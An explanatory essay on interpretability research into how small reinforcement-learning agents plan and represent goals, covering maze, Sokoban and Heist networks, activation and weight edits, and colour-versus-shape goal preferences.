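The group's work on Sokoban grew out of a small project on a recurrent convolutional network that solves mazes. The network was trained on pictures of 9×9 mazes to colour in the path between a start and a goal. The training procedure ran it for a random number of rounds before each scoring, which rewarded reaching a usable answer early.

One of the researchers then ran the network on a 33×33 maze and watched its output change over 40 rounds. The mazes have no loops, so only one path joins the start to the goal, and every other open square is on a branch that leads nowhere. The network seems to work roughly like this:

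1. It gives negative values to dead ends, which are open squares with walls on three sides, and positive values to the start and the goal.
2. In each round, the values spread to neighbouring open squares.
3. A junction stays blank until all but one of the paths leading to it have a value. If those values are all negative, the junction becomes negative too. If any is positive, it becomes positive.

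Suppose a side branch splits into two blind alleys, two and three squares long. The shorter one fills with negative values first, and the junction stays blank until the longer one has filled too. Then the junction turns negative, and the negative values spread back along the branch to the main route. In the end, only the path from start to goal is positive.

This method is called dead-end filling, and people use it to solve mazes by hand. Watching a network on one maze is weak evidence that it has learned this method, but *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* also provides evidence that a recurrent maze network has approximately learned a form of it. The same study tested such networks on mazes that differed from the training mazes in more than size. The networks failed in a variety of ways, and it remains uncertain whether any of them has truly learned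 an algorithm.

Loops are a natural weak point because every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so a loop contains no dead end from which negative values could start. A network trained only on mazes without loops fails on mazes with them, and adding loops to a few of the training mazes helps a great deal.

The Sokoban agent also spreads positive and negative values from square to square. But its task is harder, because it has to represent the direction of each push and often choose between several workable routes.

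### The 96 channels

Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the DRC's 96 channels by watching what each one does during play.

| Group | Channels | Where the channel is active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path: box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in the channel's direction |
| Path: agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in the channel's direction |
| Path: combined | 29 | A mixture of several directions |
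| Grid next-action | 4 | The agent's square, in the channel for its next move |
| Pooled next-action | 4 | Every square, in the channel for the next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, and the other 37 channels have other roles. To check the labels, the researchers used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from five features of the current board, such as the positions of the empty targets, and 12 features of the agent's future moves. For the box channels, the predictions had a correlation of 66% with the activations, but only 21% when the regression used the board features alone, so these channels mostly contain information about the future. For the object channels, the correlation was 77% with all the features and 71% with the board features alone,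 so they mostly contain information about the current board.

Some of the 21 unlabeled channels probably carry a bit of the plan, as the path channels do. Including future moves raised the correlation for these channels from 16% to 40%.

Next, the researchers replaced the activations of a whole group of channels with a cache from a single step, which presumably erases whatever the group had built up over earlier moves. On medium-difficulty levels, this lowered the solve rate by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the 37 others. Replacing more channels should do more damage, so they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The agent normally solves 76.6% of medium levels, so these drops would leave it solving about 32%, 69% and 45%. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels, but the agent can still solve a fair number of levels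 without the plan it has accumulated.

### Plans for now and plans for later

Two boxes may have to pass through the same square at different times and leave in different directions, which a single arrow per square can't represent. The DRC has short-term path channels, which predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead very well, and long-term ones, which are better at predicting moves further off. Eight of the 30 single-direction channels are long-term, seven of them for boxes. The long-term channels probably help explain why Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the network's plan predicts its moves about 50 steps in advance.

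To see how a later move gets from one kind of channel to the other, we need the formula for a DRC layer:

c′ = f·c + i·j

h = o·tanh(c′)

Here c is the old cell state, c′ is the new one, and h is the hidden state, which is the layer's output. The factors f, i, j and o are grids as well, and convolutions compute them from the board, the layer below and the layer's own previous output. All multiplications are cell by cell. The factors f and j lie between 0 and 1, so they scale values without changing their sign, while i and o lie between −1 and 1 and can also flip the sign.

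Suppose a box is about to move right from a square, and another box will later move down from the same square. A long-term channel already marks "down" there and feeds the short-term "down" channel. The short-term "right" channel pushes j in the short-term "down" channel towards 0, which keeps "down" from appearing there. Once the agent has pushed the first box, the "right" mark disappears, j rises, and the short-term channel marks "down".

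The network carries most of the plan from one round to the next in h, not c. Setting f to its average lowered performance by only 2.66%, while doing the same to i, j or o hurt performance severely, as much as doing it to h. Each round therefore largely rewrites the plan from its previous version, and the kernels determine the new version.

### How a plan starts and grows

If a row of open floor has a box in column 2 and a target in column 7, the agent has to push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The finished plan is therefore a stripe over those five cells in a box-right channel.

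The first pieces come from kernels that process the image. In most box-right channels, such a kernel marks a few squares to the right of a box and a few squares to the left of a target. So the stripe starts at both ends, say in columns 2 and 3 and in columns 5 and 6. (One channel starts only at the box and the agent.)

Plan-extension kernels then fill the gap. In one dimension, such a kernel has three positive weights: a for the cell to the left, b for the cell itself and c for the cell to the right. The a term extends the plan forwards. If the plan pushes the box right from column 3, the box lands in column 4, and the next push can start there. The c term extends the plan backwards, because a box that has to leave column 5 to the right may have arrived from column 4. Both ends reach column 4 in the next round, which completes the plan. The values spread as in the corridor example at the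 start, but they now mark a route and not just a distance.

The weights thus encode where a box ends up after a push, the kind of rule that planning researchers call a transition model. The network learned this Sokoban rule from only pictures and rewards.

Turn kernels extend a plan around corners by connecting channels for different directions. If a box moves right from column 6 and lands in column 7, a turn kernel can place a mark at column 7 in the box-down channel. Turn kernels have smaller weights than straight kernels, so a plan tends to run straight until something blocks it.

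In our row, the extension kernels would extend the stripe past the target into column 7 and beyond, and behind the box into column 1. The object channels and the kernels that process the image counteract this by adding negative values at targets, beside boxes and at walls. As the agent follows the plan, similar negative values at the new positions of the agent and the box erase the moves already made.

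The network is messier than this account suggests. The clean kernels in the researchers' diagrams are averages over many kernels, and most of the individual kernels they show connecting box-down channels to each other don't have the ideal pattern. Many channels are also off by a square, and in some of them, including one of the box-down channels in the middle layer, a negative activation marks a planned move. To write an arrow into such a channel, an editor has to know its sign as well as its offset.

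### Pruning a bad route

The extension kernels spread negative values as readily as positive ones. Taufeeque and colleagues followed this through one 20×20 level, in which the plan grows backwards from the target and runs into trouble:

1. At a junction, the plan could go on straight up or turn left. The straight kernels are stronger, so it goes up.
2. It reaches a wall, turns, and then runs into a second wall.
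3. The o grid is strongly negative at the second wall, which makes the hidden state there negative.
4. The kernels carry the negative value back along the route towards the junction.
5. The wrong branch weakens at the junction, and the plan grows along the other one.

The plan had grown backwards in time, from the target towards the box, so returning to the junction means moving forwards in time. The forward kernels can therefore carry the negative value back to the junction, and backtracking requires no separate mechanism.

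To test this explanation, the researchers reversed the sign of the negative value at the second wall. The network then kept the wrong branch, and its final plan went through the wall. This is good causal evidence, but it comes from a single level.

The Sokoban agent closely resembles the maze network in that both spread negative values back from dead ends. But the maze network fills in all the dead ends until only the path remains, while the Sokoban agent grows a route first and prunes it when it fails. A level with open floor usually has many routes that never hit a dead end, and pruning alone can't choose between them.

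### One box with two equal routes

To see how the network makes that choice, the researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first, the channels for the two routes had similar activations. During the first two moves, the slightly stronger route, which begins with "down", took over and the other faded.

This happens because the kernels connecting short-term box channels of different directions have negative weights at the same square. Each direction suppresses the others there and supports itself, so one direction's small lead grows.

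As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose that at the box's square "down" starts at 0.50 and "right" at 0.45. In each round, a direction's new value is 1.5 times its old value, minus the other direction's old value, and anything below 0 becomes 0.

| Round | Down | Right | Down, no suppression | Right, no suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
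| 2 | 0.275 | 0 | 1.125 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0 | 1.69 | 1.52 |

The gap between the two grows by a factor of 2.5 each round until one of them reaches 0. Without the suppression, both keep growing. In the real network, both routes likewise stayed active when Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero.

The long-term channels don't take part in this competition. If they did, a move planned for later would compete with the move planned for now, even though the two don't conflict.

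If the network really chooses between equal routes this way, the timing of an edit should matter a lot. In the toy example, an early push of 0.1 would be enough to reverse the outcome, but after two rounds there would be nothing left of "right" to strengthen. This may be why, in the earlier probe experiments, a single edit on the first move could make a hesitating agent commit to either of two equally long paths. It may also be related to an effect that the researchers list as unexplained, in which moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changes which plan the network picks, regardless of which plan is best. A contest that magnifies small leads would have this effect, though it wouldn't explain where the leads come from.

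The suppression appears early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the weights that connect each direction's channels to themselves (self) and to those of other directions (cross), and tracked

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

This measure jumped from about −1 to +1 between 10 and 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. It is a little misleading because it equals +1 whenever the self weight is positive and the cross weight is negative, however small they are. The weights kept growing afterward, to about 0.5 for self and 0.2 in magnitude for cross.

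The researchers also trained four more DRCs from different random starting weights. An automatic labelling method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. All four had extension kernels, and most had the suppression pattern. So the mechanism isn't specific to one training run. But all five networks have the same architecture, and a network of another type could plan differently.

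### From the plan to a move, and back through edits

The box's route determines where the agent has to stand. To push a box down, the agent must be one square above it, and one agent-down channel is a copy of a box-down channel shifted up one square. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box.

The network has to extract one move from this map. Suppose the agent is in row 1, the box is directly below it in row 2, and the plan is to push the box down to row 5. The box moves down from rows 2, 3 and 4, and the agent from rows 1, 2 and 3. If we subtract the box's moves from the agent's, rows 2 and 3 cancel, and the only positive value left is in row 1, where the agent is. Such subtractions help produce the grid next-action channels in the second of the three rounds. The network then takes the maximum over the whole grid and copies it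 to every square of the pooled next-action channel, which the dense layers read in the last round.

Researchers can intervene at any of these stages. Taufeeque and colleagues did so to make the agent take a randomly chosen move, and compared the results with those of edits made using the probes from their earlier study.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% (±0.2) |
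| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% (±0.4) |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% (±1.9) |
| Box channels | 86.3% (±2.1) |
| Agent channels | 53.2% (±2.1) |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% (±2.5) |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% (±0.7) |

Editing a pooled next-action channel works nearly every time, but the editor has to choose every move, as with raising channel 121 at the end of the maze network. For that reason, the highest success rates aren't the most interesting results.

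An edit to a box channel specifies where a box should go from a certain square, and the network computes how the agent should get behind it. The 86.3% result for box-channel edits is therefore better evidence that the researchers found the plan itself. However, the result is only 3.8 points above the probe's, and the two error ranges overlap. Adding the agent channels to the box channels helps very little, as one would expect if the agent's route is mostly derived from the box's.

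Pruning may explain some of the failures. If the new arrow leads a box into a corner, the negative values from the walls will counteract the edit.

### Making the plan reach further

All of these edits change activations, and their effect ends soon after the editing stops. Knowing what the kernels do also makes it possible to edit the weights, which changes the agent permanently.

With a small probe in place of its dense layers, the DRC can play on larger boards than those it trained on, but Taufeeque and colleagues had found that it can fail on simple large levels. One such level is a zigzag of alleys, which the network solves only up to 15×15. It solves the level with the pruned branch at 20×20 but fails at 30×30 and 40×40.

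This happens because activations in the box channels fade as the plan gets longer, and after 10 to 15 squares they are too weak to extend it further. The network never needed longer stretches in training, so the kernels are only as strong as a 10×10 board requires.

The researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and the other level up to 40×40, which is 16 times the area of the boards it trained on. With a factor of 1.4, the plan could get stuck in a loop that the network could not prune, while the activations on other squares changed chaotically from move to move. Scaling all the weights, or only the path-channel kernels, worked less well.

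A rough calculation shows why the useful range is narrow. Suppose the plan keeps 85% of its strength with each further square. After 15 squares, 9% is left, and after 40 squares, 0.15%. Multiplying by 1.2 turns 0.85 into 1.02, so the plan no longer fades. Multiplying by 1.4 turns it into 1.19, which doubles the strength every four squares until the tanh caps it. Negative values may then have trouble overturning a bad route, since every route is close to the maximum. The real network isn't this simple, and on much larger levels even the strengthened plan fades again.

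This is the clearest practical gain from understanding the mechanism. A linear probe would have shown that the plan in a 40×40 level is too short, but not which kernels to strengthen. The edit makes the agent better at what it already does but doesn't change its goal.

### Does the network have a value function?

Taufeeque and colleagues first posted the study in June 2025 under the title *Interpreting learned search*, with bolder claims about their findings. They argued that the activations in the path channels work much like a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the future reward from a given situation. They also called the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which may not be the goal its training rewarded. In the June version they concluded that such systems exist, which had been an open question.

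The activations can be interpreted as a value function because they combine evidence about routes and determine which one the network keeps. Negative values weaken a route that doesn't work, and the network chooses the strongest direction.

The main reason for doubt, found in the same version, is that the activations don't capture the length of a plan at all, according to the researchers. Every step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a route with 12 pushes earns at least 0.6 less than one with 6. The agent usually prefers the shorter route because that route connects to the target first and then suppresses competing routes. The researchers consider the activations' insensitivity to length a benign difference between the learned value function and the reward. But activations that are the same for a short and a long route to the same target look more like a record that the route works than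 an estimate of reward. The DRC has a separate output that does estimate future reward, and the researchers think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels.

The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, no longer mentions a value function. It describes the kernels as "part of a learned transition model" and the whole as a "planning-like algorithm". An appendix to the conference-format paper still lists a value function among the four parts of a search algorithm, and states that the paper finds a counterpart for each part in the DRC. In the conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues settle on the phrase "sort of a value function" and still describe the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

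The experiments are the same under either description. The talk defines search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best according to some criterion. The DRC extends several partial routes at once and drops most of them, so it fits the first half of the definition fairly well. It fits the second half if reaching the target first counts as a criterion. A full account of its search would also have to explain what makes the network switch between boxes, which it sometimes does halfway through a plan to save steps. The researchers can't yet explain this.

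### Nobody has moved a target

When Taufeeque and colleagues introduced their Sokoban work in 2024, they described a longer-term plan to detect mesa-optimizers automatically, understand their goals, and modify "the goals or planning procedures". Strengthening the kernels modifies a planning procedure, whereas modifying a goal would mean something like getting the agent to treat an empty floor square as a target.

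The eight object channels are the natural place to try moving a target. Three of them follow the objects on the board, with correlations between 96% and 99% in the regression. But all the channel edits in the study concern planned moves or the next move, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that edits the object channels to move a target.

Such an edit might not work. The maze agent receives the image only at its first layer, so halfway through the network, the cheese channels are among the few places from which later layers can get the cheese's location. The DRC feeds the encoded board into all three layers in every round, nine times per move. Kernels start new routes directly from the encoded targets, and the object channels seem to help mainly with stopping a route at its destination. A false peak in an object channel might therefore stop a route at the wrong square without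 starting a new one from there, while the real target would still attract boxes.

An editor could change the encoded board instead, but because the encoder has no non-linear steps, swapping in the encoding of a board with a target at another square would amount to painting the target on the image. This would reveal little about the network's internals. A more informative experiment would write a short backward route that ends at the chosen square into the box channels, suppress the routes to one real target, and leave the rest to the extension kernels. Success would have to be judged by whether a box reaches the chosen square and stays there, because the game would never count the level as solved.

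## The Heist agent, whose targets differ in kind as well as place

The maze has only one kind of target, cheese, and any Sokoban box can go on any target, so those agents mostly need to represent where things are. Heist, another Procgen game, has up to four kinds of object on the board at once, and the agent has to visit them in a fixed order. A master's student at the University of Cape Town trained a network on Heist to find out how it keeps track of its current target, and summarised the thesis in a 2026 post.

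The player moves through a maze to steal a gem, which lies behind up to three coloured locks. The matching keys are scattered through the level, and those the player holds appear in the top-right corner of the screen, according to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the benchmark. The player has to collect the blue key first, then the green one, then the red one, because each lock is out of reach until the previous one is open. According to *EnvGen* (2024), the game gives points only for stealing the gem, not for collecting keys.

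The student's network has five convolutional layers, while the maze agent's has 15. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) designed the smaller network for *Understanding RL Vision* by simplifying the larger one to make it easier to interpret. They removed the residual connections, so no information can bypass a layer. The first layer, conv1a, has 16 channels, and the other four, conv2a, conv2b, conv3a and conv4a, have 32 each. Pooling shrinks the grids from 64×64 to about 8×8 by conv4a, and dense layers follow.

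This small network failed to learn the game from a few hundred fixed levels. With unlimited new levels and about 800 million steps, it reached an average reward of 9.99 out of 10.

### Same place, different object

To separate what an object is from where it is, the student put the agent at the foot of a T-shaped maze, with one object at the end of an arm, and let it play a single game. At every step they made four versions of the current image, with a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem in the same spot. They ran the network on all four and recorded each channel's activation, averaged over its whole grid. The rest of the image was identical across versions, so any difference in activation had to come from the kind of object.

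The same channels responded to all four objects, at a different level for each, though the student had expected some channels to respond to the blue key, others to the green key, and so on. When the student plotted a channel's average over the game, the lines for the four objects were nearly parallel. The correlation between them averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a.

Correlation compares the shapes of two lines and ignores their levels. The sequences −5, −4, −2 and −3, −2, 0 have a correlation of 1, although each value in the second is higher by 2. The student therefore concluded that the network encodes the kind of object in the strength of the activation, not in which channel is active.

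The high correlations alone don't prove that the same channels respond to the different objects. The agent takes the same walk in all four versions, so a channel that responded only to the agent and the walls would give four identical lines. The gaps between the lines are evidence that these channels also respond to the object, and because the gaps appear in shared channels, they are also evidence against specialised ones. Each line is an average over the grid, so it doesn't show whether a gap comes from the object's own cell or from small changes everywhere.

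Activation strength plays a similar role in language models. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that when a single neuron responds to several concepts, each concept tends to have its own range of activations. Removing one concept by intervening only within its range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to the other concepts than silencing the whole neuron.

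### One number for a whole layer

If strength encodes the kind of object, changing it might change which object the agent goes for. The student tested this in a cross-shaped maze with the four objects in separate arms and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them.

Without an edit, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time, although it could have gone straight to the gem, the only object that gives a reward. In ordinary levels with a blue key, the agent always needs that key, so going to it first was never a mistake in training. The cross maze is the kind of new situation in which goal misgeneralisation appears, though at the benchmark's usual discount a 20-step detour reduces the gem's value to the agent by only about 2%.

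The edit, called offset steering, adds the same number to every activation in one layer. The student tried many numbers in several layers.

| Layer | Number added | Object the agent took | Share of games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |

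The student steered the agent to the gem most often by editing conv1a, where the best offset worked 50% of the time. At conv4a, the best offset worked 3% of the time. With extreme offsets, the agent more often collected nothing, but it still navigated well over most of the range.

The 94% for the green key is striking for such a crude edit. The offset is the same in every cell, so it contains no information about where the green key is. The network must have supplied the location, so the edit retargets the agent rather than just pushing it in some direction. The student also tried difference vectors for particular objects, as Mini and colleagues had done with the cheese, but these were far less effective.

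### Why the right offset is hard to predict

The student explains the green key result by how activations change during an ordinary game. In conv4a, they are strongly negative at the start and rise each time the agent collects something. In one game, the average of channel 18 went from −12.6 to −0.8. On this account, a positive offset makes the layer resemble a later stage of the game, when the agent has collected the blue key and the green one is next.

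By that reasoning, a larger positive offset should bring out the red key, but in conv4a the red key's peak was at −5.8. The student is unsure why and suggests the values might wrap around.

A scale in an unexpected order would also produce this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the green key gives an activation of −7, the blue key −2 and the red key +4, and that the agent goes to the object whose activation is closest to −2. Normally that is the blue key. Adding 5 moves the green key to −2, and subtracting 6 moves the red key there. The order green, blue, red has nothing to do with the rules of the game, so someone editing the activations could discover it only by measuring. The order would have to be different in conv2a, where a positive offset sends the agent to the red key.

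The way the edit passes through the network makes prediction harder still. In Hilton and colleagues' design, a ReLU follows every convolution. If the Heist network has one too, and the edit comes before it, the later layers receive

max(0, x + c)

where x is the original activation and c the offset. With c = 4.8, every cell above −4.8 gets through, instead of every cell above 0. This happens in all 32 channels at once, whatever their usual range. How many cells get through depends on the maze, and their effect on the agent's moves depends on thousands of weights in the dense layers. One could compute the result for a given image, but only by running the network, which is the same as trying the offset out.

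People who steer language models have the same difficulty, and according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) they mostly choose the strength of an edit by ad hoc tuning. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) instead fixes the strength on validation data before the final tests, as *Policy Gradient Steering* did for its gridworld agent. The Heist percentages are the peaks of a sweep over many offsets, and such peaks tend to be slightly higher than the results of repeating the edit on new mazes.

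### Marks on the parts of the maze still to visit

The offset is the same for every cell, but the activations themselves form a map. The student found that in individual conv4a channels, the strongly negative cells followed the layout of the maze and covered the areas where the agent still had something to collect. When the agent picked up an object, the activations around it jumped to nearly zero. The student calls this spatial gating.

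To test whether the agent uses this map, the student clamped the activations to zero in some regions. In the cross maze, they did this for three of the four arms, and the agent went to the remaining arm in 100% of the tests. The edit didn't change the maze, so the agent could still have entered the other arms.

The student then shuffled the objects between the arms. Clamping an arm kept the agent out of it regardless of which object was there, so the edit acts on the place, not the object. Next they removed channels one at a time for as long as the edit kept working. The remaining 13 of the 32 channels were enough to keep the agent out of a clamped region every time. Removing a single one of these could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

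The network's design partly explains the 100%. It has no residual connections, so all information about the left arm must pass through conv4a to reach the later layers. In the maze agent, other channels still carried information about the real cheese after an edit to channel 55, and the Sokoban agent receives the board again in every round. The clamp in the Heist network has no such competing signal, except that cells outside the clamped region may carry some information about it, since by conv4a a cell in the middle of the grid can depend on the entire image. The finding that 13 channels suffice is more informative, because the other 19 still hold whatever information they had about the clamped arm.

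These activations also reach zero in ordinary play, so the objection that an edit pushes the network out of its normal range is much weaker here than it was for the +5.5 clamp in the maze.

The meaning of the negative values is less certain. The student describes them both as marking areas worth visiting and as suppressing objectives until their turn comes. If a negative value suppressed an objective, clamping it to zero should have drawn the agent there. The agent stayed away, which favours the first interpretation.

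The clamp's effect also depends on where the network applies its ReLU. If a ReLU comes directly after conv4a, it turns both −12 and 0 into 0, so clamping a negative cell to zero changes nothing in later layers. The clamp would then have to work by erasing positive activations in the same regions, and the negative areas in channel 18 would be a by-product. The network might instead pool before it applies the ReLU. Hilton and colleagues' design uses L2 pooling, which squares the values it combines, so −12 would count as much as +12 and the clamp would erase a strong signal.

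Clamping only the negative cells would distinguish between these possibilities. In either case, the edit shows that the cells matching a place contain information about it and that the agent acts on that information.

### Checking for hidden channels

The shared channels could be a sign of a tidier code underneath. A network with more concepts than channels sometimes stores each concept as a mixture of channels, so that every single channel appears to respond to several things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can often undo such mixing. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a longer list of numbers, called latents, of which only a few may differ from zero at any time. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, writes this as

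x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x)·d_i

where x is the list of channel values at one cell, b is a fixed baseline, f_i(x) is the strength of latent i, and d_i is the mixture of channels that belongs to it. Gorton applied SAEs to an image classifier in which one neuron responded to curves of two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into two detectors for one orientation each, plus a leftover detector for both.

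The student trained five SAEs each for conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many latents as channels. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the agent achieved 102% of its original performance for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a. If the network had a separate code for each kind of object, some latents should have specialised in the blue key, others in the green key, and so on.

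To look for coding by strength, the student built a fork-shaped maze with an object at the end of each arm. They clamped one channel at one cell to a range of values and recorded which object the agent went to, then did the same with single latents. Many channels could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on the value. The latents behaved the same way, and the student concluded that coding by strength is a real property of the network.

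This check is weaker than it looks, because an SAE can pass it without separating anything. Latents usually can't be negative, so copying a channel takes two, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. Copying 32 channels takes 64 latents, and the SAE has 128, so it could reconstruct the channels almost perfectly just by copying them.

Whether an SAE copies a network's combined features or separates them depends on how strongly its training penalises active latents. In Gorton's network, as the penalty increased, the leftover detector for both orientations shrank and the two single-orientation detectors grew. Repeating the experiment on the Heist network would show whether the shared latents remain under a stronger penalty.

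The clamps in the fork maze are also hard to interpret. Most of the successful ones used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, and the student treats them as a probe of the learned weights rather than an imitation of normal play. Because the agent moves towards the clamped cell, a value that sends it to the green key might represent "green key", or it might just be strong enough to attract the agent to the arm containing that key.

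### A place has an address

To keep the agent out of the left arm, an editor needs only the cells that cover that arm, whatever object is there. No one has found a cell or channel in conv4a that does the same for "green key". To make the agent go for the green key, the editor has to shift the entire layer by an amount found through trial and error.

Clamping can produce the same behaviour if the editor knows where the green key is and clamps every other arm. The editor has to find the key again in each new maze, and if the key moves to a clamped arm, the edit keeps the agent away from it. The offset works wherever the key is, but it can't select one of two green keys, and there is no rule for finding the offset for another object.

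In other networks, a particular kind of object can have its own channel or direction. Hilton and colleagues trained the same five-layer design on CoinRun, a game in which the agent dodges buzzsaws and enemies on its way to a coin. They found directions in one layer's activations that corresponded to particular objects, and most of these directions were each close to a single channel. They edited the next layer's weights to ignore the direction for buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to other causes stayed about the same.

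The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, more than the edited agent did, so the network evidently had other ways to detect them. Still, the edit targeted one kind of object wherever it appeared and needed no trial-and-error offset.

The Heist network may have such addresses in its first layer. The student found single channels in conv1a that identified an object with more than 90% accuracy, five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. A linear probe trained on all of conv1a was right only 20% of the time, but the probe is probably at fault. A probe with access to every channel can in principle do at least as well as the best single channel, but this one had about 65,000 inputs and may not have learned to.

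Probes on whole layers identified the current target with 96.6% accuracy in conv2a and 99.3% in conv3a. Accuracy fell to 76.8% in the second dense layer, where probes for the agent's direction did best, at 67.3%. Like the maze agent, the Heist agent seems to represent its target in the convolutional layers and convert it to a direction later. The student didn't report silencing the blue-key channels in conv1a, which would be the counterpart of Hilton and colleagues' edit. If the agent then ignored the blue key and went to the green one, the kind of object would be encoded in specific channels after all, but in an earlier layer than those where the student looked for it.

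### One small network

These results come from one game and one compressed network, mostly from a single checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). The student confirmed that the spatial gating persists at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels change, so the 13 channels that suffice at one checkpoint may not suffice at the next.

Network size could matter most for the coding by strength. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks of different sizes to repeat a list of symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, stored the symbols on top of one another at different scales, so that only the size of the numbers showed which position a symbol belonged to. Networks with enough units stored each position in its own part of the state.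 Swapping a symbol by replacing a separate part of the state worked 0% of the time in the smallest networks and 100% of the time in the largest one, which had 1,024 units.

The Heist network has 32 channels, compared with 128 in the maze agent at the layer that marks the cheese. A full-size network trained on Heist might likewise develop separate channels for the blue, green and red keys, and someone editing those channels could then choose the kind of target as directly as its location. The student suggests that a larger architecture might solve the game differently, and considers repeating the work on other networks and games the most important next step.

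## Goals that are not places on a board

Many goals are defined by something other than a location, as when an agent in Heist seeks the green key rather than a particular arm of the maze. An agent may also prefer one colour, shape or route to another, or pursue a goal given in words. These goals have no square to mark, so an editor needs another way to find which activations to change and by how much.

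### Colours and shapes

Brown and Young trained convolutional agents to walk to a single object in 8×8 mazes. There were 12 possible objects, each a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on one for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. Brown and Young then put each agent into mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, in 100 games for each of 276 pairs. Some of the test objects had a colour or shape that had never marked a goal in training.

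Many of the agents had trained in mazes that also held an unrewarded object, so their training did reward choosing one object over another. But this covered at most two of the 276 pairs for any one agent, and the agents' choices were fairly consistent across the rest. Brown and Young fitted Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, to three-quarters of an agent's pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally guided the agents more than colour. They were drawn most to crosses and least to black, which is also the colour of the walls. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, whereas one trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects.

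A small model of how preferences form explains much of this. In a simplified version that ignores interactions between features, the pull of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, v_c + v_s. Training on the object raises this sum to a fixed target T. The two features share the increase in proportion to k_c and k_s, which measure how readily the network learns each of them:

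new v_c = v_c + (T − v_c − v_s) · k_c / (k_c + k_s)

The same formula, with k_s on top, gives the new v_s. Brown and Young's fit puts T at about 1.43, and k at about 4.5 for red, 8.9 for cross and 3.5 for diamond. If all values start at zero, the simplified model gives:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
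| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

In the last row, the diamond keeps its value although the second stage never rewards it. The cross ends up with less than half the value it gets when the agent trains on red crosses alone, because red already accounts for much of the agent's attraction to red crosses. The real agents showed both effects. The full model, with 57 fitted parameters in total for all 298 agents, predicted the favourite in 87.7% of pairs that had a clear favourite.

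The value of red is part of Brown and Young's model of the agents. They didn't edit the networks' activations, so it's an open question whether the networks contain a corresponding value that an editor could change. They changed a preference only by further training, which tended to add a new goal on top of the old one.

One might try to edit the preference internally by finding a channel that responds to red things and multiplying all of its cells by the same factor. If this changed the preference itself, the agent's choice should flip wherever the two objects are, and the agent should still walk competently to either object alone. Clamping a single cell could also send the agent to the other object, but only in one maze, because the cell would mark the object's place, not its colour. Even the channel-wide edit might work unevenly, because about 98% of the weights in these networks are in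 the dense layer that reads the last grids, and that layer has separate weights for each of a channel's 144 cells.

The network may also lack the feature the editor has in mind. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, apparently preferring colour to shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

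A digital image stores separate red, green and blue grids, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and which one it learns to use is arbitrary. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered their agents a green line instead of a red one, many chose the green line over the yellow gem, but others still preferred the gem. The agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. On a plain black background, agents trained on a yellow line split about evenly between a red line and a green one.

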